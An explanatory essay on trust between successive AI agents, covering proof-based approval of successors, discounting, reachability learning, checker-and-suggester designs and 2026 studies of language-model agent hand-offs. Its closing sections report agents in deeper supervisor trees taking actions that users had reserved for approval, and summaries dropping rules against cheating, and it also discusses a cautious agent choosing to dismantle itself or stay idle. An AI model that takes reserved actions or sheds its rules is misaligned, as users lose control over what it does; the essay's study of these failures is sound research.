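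In the third test, an agent faces a decision that would take a great deal of computing, and sees an exact copy of itself that has already made the same decision. Even though the agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, an agent using κ cannot save the effort by doing what the copy did. The copy has proved its action safe for κ steps, from which the agent may infer only that the action is safe for κ−1 steps, one fewer than it needs. The agent can still trust a copy about later decisions.

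One reader of Demski's post thought that the agent was right to refuse. In the reader's example, a perfectly reliable predictor tells the agent, "You are about to take action *a*." The agent infers that it must have a proof that *a* is safe, so it takes *a*, which could be any action, including opening the valve. The reader argued that some version of the agent must have done the checking for every decision. Demski then changed the problem so that the copy must have decided on its own, or at least must stand at the end of a well-founded chain of copies.

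## 2014 to 2026: discounting the future

A goal can also give agents a reason to hurry without a date or a countdown, if a late press is worth less than an early one. This is called discounting. Suppose that every step with the button down earns one point, and that a point earned at step $t$ is worth $0.99^t$. If an agent presses the button at step $n$ and it stays down, the run is worth

$$0.99^n + 0.99^{n+1} + 0.99^{n+2} + \cdots = 100 \cdot 0.99^n.$$

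A press is worth 100 at step 0, 99 at step 1, and about 37 at step 100. A run without a press is worth 0. A late press is always worth something, whereas with a deadline, nothing the agents do after missing it matters.

Fallenstein and Soares adopted discounting for another reason, to bring comparisons that depend on the whole future within reach of limited trust.

### From an endless sum to a for-every sentence

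Let $f$ be the agent's fallback, and let $u_t(a)$, a number from 0 to 1, be the points earned at step $t$ if the agent takes an action $a$. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of step $t$, such as $0.99^t$, and suppose that all the weights add up to a finite total $c$. To take $a$ instead of $f$, the agent has to prove

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, u_t(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, u_t(f).$$

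A machine cannot finish adding up either side. Fallenstein and Soares therefore replace the inequality with an endless list of finite ones. For every $T$ and every $T'$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_t\, u_t(a) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{T'} \gamma_t\, u_t(f).$$

The left side is what $a$ earns through step $T$ plus the most it could earn afterwards, one point at every step. The right side is what the fallback earns through step $T'$.

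The two versions are equivalent. If the original inequality holds, so does each finite inequality, because the left side of the finite inequality is at least the full total for $a$, which is at least the full total for $f$, which is at least the partial total on the right side. Conversely, suppose all the finite inequalities hold. As $T$ grows, the allowance for later steps shrinks to 0, so the left side approaches the full total for $a$. As $T'$ grows, the right side approaches the full total for $f$. The original inequality therefore holds.

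The infinite second sum on the left equals $c$ minus the sum of the weights through step $T$. If the points, the weights and $c$ are all computable fractions, a machine can check the inequality for any given $T$ and $T'$. The claim is then a for-every sentence, so the limited trust that Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories provides is enough for an agent to accept a successor's proof of it.

The words "at least as good" are essential because an agent that believes only that its successor's theory is consistent can accept a proof that a plan is no worse than the fallback, but not a proof that it is better. "Strictly better than the fallback" is a there-exists sentence: for some $T$ and $T'$, what $a$ has earned by step $T$ exceeds what the fallback has earned by step $T'$ plus the most it could still earn.

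### The fallback sets the floor

Suppose the fallback is to press the button now, which is worth 100. An agent that defers loses the point for step 0, so it can earn at most 99. With $T = 0$, the left side is 99, and the right side passes 99 once the machine has added up the fallback's first 459 steps, so a finite calculation rules out deferral. A consistent theory that can carry out this calculation does not prove that deferral is at least as good, so the agent presses.

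Without the discount, a later press was worth exactly as much as an immediate one, so an agent that expected a later press could justify waiting. A 1% loss from waiting is enough to make pressing immediately the better choice.

Discounting also allows plans that take several steps, which the goal "by step $t+\kappa$" did not. Suppose the button is under a cover, and the fallback is to walk over, lift the cover and press at step 2, which is worth 98.01. The first agent can start walking and hand the rest of the plan to its successor as the successor's fallback. For any rewrite, Fallenstein and Soares require the agent to prove that the new fallback, if the successor followed it, would do at least as well as the old one.

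The condition also stops agents from extending a delay. If the fallback is to press at step 100, the line of agents may wait until then. But an agent cannot pass on the fallback "press at step 101", because its value is 36.2 instead of 36.6.

The result is very different if the fallback is to do nothing, which Fallenstein and Soares suggest as a starting point because it is unlikely to destroy the world. If nobody presses the button, the fallback earns 0, so the right side is 0 for every $T'$. The left side is never negative, so every action meets the test, including waiting forever. A good suggester may still get the button pressed, but the discount guarantees a press only if the fallback already leads to one.

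An agent also cannot simply use "carry on as I am" as its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares find this difficulty in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Such a proof needs an upper limit on how well the present program would do. But the program cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it were, the program would approve any proposal, and the component that makes proposals might happen to make the best possible one each time. The program therefore cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

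### A soft horizon

With a discount of 0.99, the steps from $n$ onwards carry a share $0.99^n$ of the total weight, which falls below 1% after 459 steps. With a discount of 0.999, this takes about 4,600 steps. The discount therefore determines roughly how far ahead the agents look, although the weight declines gradually, with no fixed cutoff.

Discounting weakens prohibitions too. Suppose each step with the valve shut earns a point and the discount factor is 0.99. If the valve is open at step 0 and shut forever after, the run is worth 99. If it is shut through step 458 and open forever after, the run is worth slightly more, 99.01, so the agents would choose it. It would be better to discount only the button goal and keep an absolute prohibition on opening the valve, since a line of agents can pass on that prohibition without discounting it.

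### Agents that are certain and wrong

The person who presented the button paradox in the online discussion also restated it using reflective oracles instead of proofs. These oracles answer questions about programs that can themselves consult them. An oracle compares the probability of a program's output with a given number. When the two are exactly equal, it may answer either way, which prevents contradictions.

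Let $q_i$ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ has to press if $q_{i+1}$ is below 1. If $q_{i+1}$ is exactly 1, it may press or not.

Every $q_i$ must then be 1. Suppose some $q_i$ were below 1. A press by agent $i+1$ or later is also a press by agent $i$ or later, so $q_{i+1}$ would be below 1 too. Agent $i$ would then have to press, which would make $q_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. But if every $q_i$ is 1, every agent is free to defer, and the oracle's answers remain consistent with one another even if every agent does. In that case nobody ever presses, although each agent is certain that somebody will.

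The oracle does not have to give these answers, since it is also consistent for some agents to press. But nothing rules out the bad case, in which nobody presses. In that case, the only condition on the probabilities is $q_i = q_{i+1}$, which any constant satisfies.

Discounting changes this condition. Let $v_i$ be the value that agent $i$ expects, on a scale where an immediate press is worth 1. If nobody presses, the condition becomes $v_i = 0.99\,v_{i+1}$, and so

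$$v_i = 0.99^n\, v_{i+n} \le 0.99^n \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Only $v_i = 0$ satisfies this. When each agent's expectation rests on the next agent's, discounting now shrinks it to zero unless some agent eventually presses. The agents would not defer anyway, because waiting is worth at most 0.99 and pressing is worth 1.

The same false expectations can mislead programs that learn by trial and error, which often estimate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions, one leading to the goal, which has value 1, and the other to a dead end that only leads back to itself. Without discounting, any value satisfies the equation for the dead end, including 2, and a program that settled on 2 would choose the dead end.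 With any discount factor below 1, the only solution is 0. Xuan and colleagues show that discounting is unnecessary if the value of every such dead end is fixed at 0.

### Continuous utility

Fallenstein suggested a more general remedy for the oracle problem: allow only utility functions that are continuous, which means that sufficiently late actions can have only a small effect. One might then prove that the agents act optimally. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give an exact definition for a function $f$ that assigns a score to every run:

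$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\;\; \exists H:\quad \text{if two runs share their first } H \text{ steps, their scores differ by at most } \varepsilon.$$

A discounted total satisfies this continuity condition, but an eventual goal that scores 1 if a press ever happens and 0 otherwise does not. For any $H$, a run with its first press after step $H$ has the same first $H$ steps as a run with no press, yet their scores differ by 1. If only finitely many events are possible at each step, a goal scored only 0 or 1 is continuous exactly when some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is met. Requiring continuity therefore means replacing "at some time" with a different goal.

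The person who had restated the paradox thought that continuous utility might be what we want, but was not sure, and asked in return whether there is any time $t$ such that a wonderful human civilisation that exists for $t$ steps and then dies is almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. If utility is continuous, there must be such a $t$, however strictly one reads "almost". With a discount of 0.99 and a point for each good step, 459 steps are worth more than 99% of an endless future. If the discount is closer to 1, $t$ is larger but still finite.

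Many people would answer no, and I see no way for them to keep a continuous utility function. A discount is easier to defend when it represents a risk. If the world has a 1% chance of ending at each step, an agent that plans a press $n$ steps ahead has a $0.99^n$ chance of surviving to make it. The agent can discount that press without thinking that later lives matter less. But then the discount has to match the actual risk, and designers cannot choose it just to make agents hurry.

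### Which goals can be learned by trial

Eventual goals pose a separate problem for agents that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment whose probabilities it does not know, and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that scores well. Researchers would like a guarantee that after a number of trials fixed in advance, the policy is very probably close to the best one. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown probabilities.

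Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such a guarantee exists for a goal in temporal logic exactly when a fixed number of steps always settles whether the goal is met. In their basic example, the program starts in a room with two levers. In one environment, each pull of the left lever opens the door to the goal with a small probability $p$, and each pull of the right lever opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens and the program can pull again. In the other environment, the levers are swapped.

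The best policy is to keep pulling the correct lever, which reaches the goal with probability 1. But until something opens, the program cannot determine which lever is correct. The chance that anything opens in $N$ pulls is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. To identify the correct lever with 90% probability, the program needs about 1,600 pulls if $p$ is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ could be even smaller, no fixed number of pulls is always enough.

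The goal "never fall through the trapdoor" fails in the same two environments. Prohibitions were the easy case for trust between agents, but they are not easy to learn, because no finite number of trials can rule out a rare accident.

Discounted totals do allow the guarantee, and Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that every continuous score does. The program picks an $H$ such that everything after step $H$ can change the score by less than the permitted error, then solves the problem for $H$ steps. With a discount of 0.99 and a permitted error of 1% of the total, $H$ is 459.

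### Discounted stand-ins for an eventual goal

A program can be given a discounted reward for reaching a goal. If the environment involves no chance and actions carry no penalty, the policy that maximizes this reward is also the best policy for reaching the goal. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, a policy that reaches the goal after $N$ steps has the value $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is the discount, and a policy that never reaches it has the value 0, so the discount only favours reaching the goal sooner.

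Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no choice of rewards and discount, made without knowing the environment's probabilities, is right for all possible probabilities. Their proof uses an environment where one route is certain to reach the goal but so slow that a quicker route with some risk of failure earns more. If the goal is to press a button once, rewarding the long-run average of points instead of a discounted total works, with one point for every step after the press. If the goal is to press it infinitely often, no single reward scheme based on averages is right in every environment, because presses can become so rare that they barely affect the average.

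Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, examined how close to 1 the discount must be to avoid trading success for speed. Suppose one policy always succeeds and takes three or four steps with equal probability, while another takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time. If the reward is discounted once for each step after the first, a discount of 0.99 favours the certain policy, by 0.975 to 0.891, and a discount of 0.9 favours the risky one, by 0.81 to 0.77. The threshold is about 0.93. They prove that a threshold below 1 exists whenever there are finitely many policies and a limit on the number of steps. Above it, the best discounted policy has the highest chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest average path to success. They used discounting to train language models that write out their reasoning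 before answering, and the models wrote less while solving as many mathematical problems as before. But the threshold depends on the problem, and for the slow routes of Alur and colleagues it can be arbitrarily close to 1.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works in stages and does not use discounting. Stage $k$ assumes that every possible event has a probability of at least $1/2^k$, and its targets are an error of at most $1/2^k$ and a chance of failure of at most $1/2^k$. Eventually the assumption is true and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the program produces is therefore optimal, but that stage can't be identified without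 knowing the environment. In tests on nine standard problems, the best policies typically appeared by the second stage. In one problem, the program's upper and lower estimates of the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16.

Those estimates also had a version of the button problem. If two situations lead only to each other, the upper estimate for each depends on the other's, so both stay at 1 even though neither leads to the goal. Palasamudram and colleagues merge such a loop into a single situation and set its value to 0.

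Even without chance, a discounted optimum can abandon the goal if actions have costs. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe a robot on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5. It starts at 0 and its goal is 5. At each step it moves up or down by one, except that moving down from 0 leaves it at 0. A step from position $x$ costs $x+1$, and the costs stop when it reaches the goal. Going straight there costs $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$, while staying at 0 costs 1 at every step forever. With a discount of 0.9, the two totals are

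$$1 + 0.9\cdot 2 + 0.81\cdot 3 + 0.729\cdot 4 + 0.6561\cdot 5 \approx 11.4 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10.$$

The best discounted policy is to stay at 0. The robot faces the same comparison at the next step and stays again, so it never reaches the goal. Unlike the agents who all left the button to one another, it has no false belief about the future. It prefers a small cost forever to larger costs soon. With a discount of 0.92 it would go, since going then totals 12.1 and staying 12.5, but on a long or steep enough path it would stay even at that discount.

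Georgiev and colleagues recommend adding up the real costs, without a discount, until the robot reaches the goal. Staying at 0 then costs infinitely much, so any route to the goal is better. An agent could also accept its successor's proof that the total cost will be at most 15, because this is a for-every sentence: at every step, the costs so far are at most 15. But every step before the goal costs at least 1, so keeping the total to 15 also requires the robot to reach the goal within 15 steps.

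## 2015 to 2026: what chains that only keep prohibitions leave undone

The robot that stays at position 0 never reaches its goal, but it also never hits anything, so it would pass an inspection that checked only for collisions. An endless chain of agents needs less trust to pass on prohibitions than any other kind of goal. A chain that never does anything keeps the valve shut as well as the best possible chain would.

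### An endless line of idle successors

Suppose the valve is the only goal, and agent 0 is considering a successor whose entire program is to leave everything alone and run the same program again at the next step. To approve it, agent 0 has to prove that the valve stays shut from step 1 on:

1. The valve is shut now, and it stays shut unless somebody opens it.
2. If the valve is shut at one step, the idle program does not touch it, so it is shut at the next step too.
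3. By induction, the valve is shut at every step.

Peano Arithmetic proves this for the entire infinite chain of successors with a single proof a few lines long. Agent 0 needs no trust axiom for this, because the idle program never acts on a proof.

A useful successor is harder to approve than an idle one. Suppose the successor is meant to repair the pipes around the valve, and makes a repair only after proving that the valve will stay shut. Agent 0 cannot foresee the repairs, so it has to trust the successor's proofs, at least about for-every sentences. An agent that searches for proofs up to some length and builds the first successor it can approve may well build the idle one. The "fallback or goal" criterion would not prevent this, since an idle successor changes nothing important.

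Idleness is not always safe, though. The proof relied on an untouched valve staying shut. If water pressure opens the valve unless somebody tightens it every hundred steps, the idle line will break the rule, and agent 0 will not find a proof that the line keeps it. "Some agent presses the button by step 7" is also a safety property, and an idle line violates it. Idle agents reliably keep only rules about what agents must not do.

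Software that guards language-model agents has the same gap, which follows from Schneider's result about monitors. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice and then hands over to a second agent, which still has to send the receipt. A guard can block a second payment, but it cannot make the second agent email the receipt if that agent never proposes to. The paper's remedy is to list the unfinished duties before the second agent proposes anything, then check its complete plan against the list. The system in *Soteria* (2026) also checks plans in advance, for example to make sure that an agent that writes a file later reads it back.

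A parent can check a plan against its list when the plan is complete. *Vingean Reflection* uses "Vingean" only for agents that can choose an action without planning everything they will do afterwards. A parent with a cleverer child is in this position, so it has no complete plan to check.

### Why a cautious agent would destroy itself

An agent may also have to choose between a useful future and an idle one for itself, as in the self-destruction problem, one of the tests from the 2015 workshop. Suppose an agent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic guards the valve and may do only what it can prove will leave the valve shut forever. This rule covers all its choices, including whether to go on existing.

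If the agent keeps its code unchanged, its later self will work on the machinery whenever it has proved in Peano Arithmetic that the valve will stay shut. To conclude from such a proof that the valve really will stay shut, the agent needs the trust axiom for its own theory, which it cannot consistently have. It can easily prove that the valve will stay shut if it dismantles itself, because nobody will be left to touch the valve, so it does that. Overwriting its program with the idle one would be just as acceptable.

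This agent need not be flawed. Everything Peano Arithmetic proves about the numbers is true, so if the agent's description of the machinery is correct, its later self would never have opened the valve. But the agent had no proof of this, and under its rule a missing proof has the same effect as a real danger.

Designers could avoid the problem by letting the agent carry on without a proof, but then they are vouching for the later self without any check by the agent. Fallenstein and Soares count carrying on unchanged as a rewrite too, so an agent that checks every other rewrite still skips the one it will probably make most often.

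The endless sequences of theories are another solution, since an agent that reasons in $T_7$ can approve a version of itself that reasons in $T_8$. The workshop's participants considered the constant edits undesirable. The edits don't help with the valve, and each one could introduce a copying fault that no proof about the code would cover.

An agent that uses κ needs no edits, but Yudkowsky objected that it trusts its later self only because it comes later. Demski was not sure how to state a stronger test that would capture the objection.

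The objection has practical consequences. The agent cannot approve an exact copy that would work on the machinery beside it in the same step, although it approves the same program one step later. An agent that uses κ can also survive without being useful, since it never starts walking to a button two steps away.

### A trusted checker and an untrusted suggester

One answer to idleness is to have one part of the agent propose actions and another enforce the rules, as the suggester and checker do in Fallenstein and Soares's design. The suggester can be any program, because the agent follows its fallback unless it receives a valid proof that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

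Separating the suggester from the checker is attractive because a short, simple program can check a proof even though finding a good action and its proof may take a far more capable one. Designers do not need to understand how the suggester works, but they do need to trust the checker, the theory, and the definition of expected utility. That definition contains nearly all of the agent's assumptions about the world.

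The checker and a harmless fallback satisfy the "almost certainly not destructive" part of Goertzel's phrase. For the opening part, "probably beneficial", Fallenstein and Soares rely on choosing a suggester that they have reason to hope will improve on the fallback. Their model includes no theorem about how often it will.

Likewise, at each hand-off a parent has to prove that its successor's fallback is at least as good as its own, and that the successor will do at least as well as that fallback.

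Both proofs hold whether the new suggester is excellent or returns an error every time. A line of agents can therefore lose all its abilities at a single hand-off without failing any check. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of ruining the suggester, and nobody repaired one, fewer than one line in a hundred would still have a working suggester after 459 rewrites. Every line would still meet the guarantee that no agent does worse than its fallback.

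A sensible parent would test a new suggester on old problems before handing over. The test gives evidence about the suggester but no proof, and the successor has to repeat it with its own successor. The parent also cannot simply demand a proof that the successor will do strictly better than the fallback, because accepting such a proof requires assuming more than consistency.

An untrusted suggester still has some power, since it chooses among all the actions that pass the check. If the expected utility depends only on the valve, the suggester can sell the pipes as long as it supplies a proof that the valve stays shut.

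### An interpreter that accepts only proved changes

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working system with the same division of labour. It changes interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. In a reflective language, a program can alter the interpreter running it. A second interpreter may run the first, a third the second, and so on, forming a tower.

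Researchers have built such languages since the 1980s, but found it very hard to prove anything about programs written in them. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that, in the setting he studied, two pieces of program are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables. Even a simplification that looks harmless could change what a program does, because another part of the program might inspect the code.

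Amin's remedy is a gate between each interpreter and the one above it. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change but must supply a proof that the changed interpreter is a conservative extension, meaning that it preserves the existing behaviour. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks formal proofs, verifies the proof before the change takes effect.

Amin gives one change that the gate admits and one that it refuses. The language puts the function before its arguments, so (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3. The expression (2 3 4) would ordinarily be an error because it has a number where the function belongs. The admitted change makes a number in that position multiply its arguments, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) is still 3. The refused change would have doubled every numerical result, making (+ 1 2) evaluate to 6, so there can be no proof that the old behaviour survives, and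 the kernel rejects the proposal.

The guarantee works like an invariant over the whole series of changes. The original interpreter trivially preserves its own behaviour, and every admitted change keeps what the previous ones preserved. The result is therefore a conservative extension of the original after any number of admitted changes.

The gate has an easier task than a parent in the tiling model. It examines a particular change before the change takes effect, so it does not need to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. Lean is also outside the interpreter, so the interpreter does not have to justify trust in its own theory. Higher levels are less simple, because a program can change the gate's criterion through the gate one level above. Amin lists among the open questions the proof theory of repeated reflection, which studies sequences of theories linked by trust axioms, such as $W_0,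 W_1, W_2, \ldots$ Another open question is which combinations of system and gate can never work.

Amin's guarantee preserves some achievements. A program that returned 3 before any changes still returns 3 after a thousand of them. But the guarantee does not require anybody to improve anything, so an interpreter that nobody ever changes satisfies it, much as the idle line satisfies the rule about the valve. It also does not require new features to be useful. A change that made (2 3 4) add the numbers and return 9 would preserve the old behaviour just as well as multiplication does.

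Some improvements cannot pass the gate. If the original interpreter mistakenly evaluated (+ 1 2) as 4, correcting it would change an existing result, so the correction would not be a conservative extension. Somebody would first have to change the criterion through the gate above.

### Hand-offs between language-model agents

Language-model agents now regularly hand work to one another without relying on proofs that the next agent can be trusted. A supervisor writes instructions for a subordinate in ordinary language, or an agent writes a summary for its own later use, and the next agent continues from that text. The theorems about trust therefore do not predict whether these agents will keep their prohibitions or finish their tasks. In two 2026 experiments, prohibitions survived the hand-offs less well than tasks did.

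Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that hand over to themselves. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a long task approaches that limit, the agent writes a summary, discards everything else and continues from the summary. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose source code it could not see. The instructions contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. A second language model read the summaries and recorded which rules were missing.

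On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth. The summaries preserved the task itself much better. How often they summarised made little difference to the scores of the two models that could take in a million tokens (fragments of words). Salle and colleagues also examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents, where the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

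They explain the difference by what the agent can look up again. Its files show what it is building and how far it has got, so it can recover an unfinished task from them. A rule such as "do not use the internet" appeared only in the text that the agent discarded, and obeying a rule leaves nothing in the files to remind a successor of it. However, a successor might not break a rule that is missing from its summary, and the test with the three rules used only two programs.

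In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted broken rules directly. They wrote 600 office tasks that each combined required work with actions the user had reserved for later approval. For example, an agent had to draft a referral letter but not fax it, although it had a tool for faxing. Nobody tried to trick the agents, so the only pressure to break a rule came from trying to finish the job.

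The agents worked alone, in networks of equals, or in trees where supervisors divided the work among the agents below them. The share of tasks in which agents completed the required work was 4.6 percentage points higher in trees with three levels than in trees with one. But the share in which an agent took a reserved action rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. A single agent with the same tools took a reserved action in at most 1% of the same tasks. The deeper trees also had more agents and more hand-offs, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from depth alone.

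Networks of equals took reserved actions in only 0.7% of tasks, but they completed 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the trees. The networks still finished most of the work, so inactivity alone does not explain how rarely they took reserved actions, but their caution did lower their completion rate.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of protecting the prohibitions. The first compared every action with the user's original request just before the agent took it. This reduced reserved actions with all six combinations of models they tested, and lowered the completion rate by 1.6 points overall. The second sent a list of permissions down the tree with the task, and each hand-off could narrow the list but not widen it. This is closer to how a line of agents passes on the rule about the valve, because each agent receives the prohibition from the one before. The list blocked up to 54.5%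 of the actions that the tasks required, and the completion rate fell by as much as 36.3 points.
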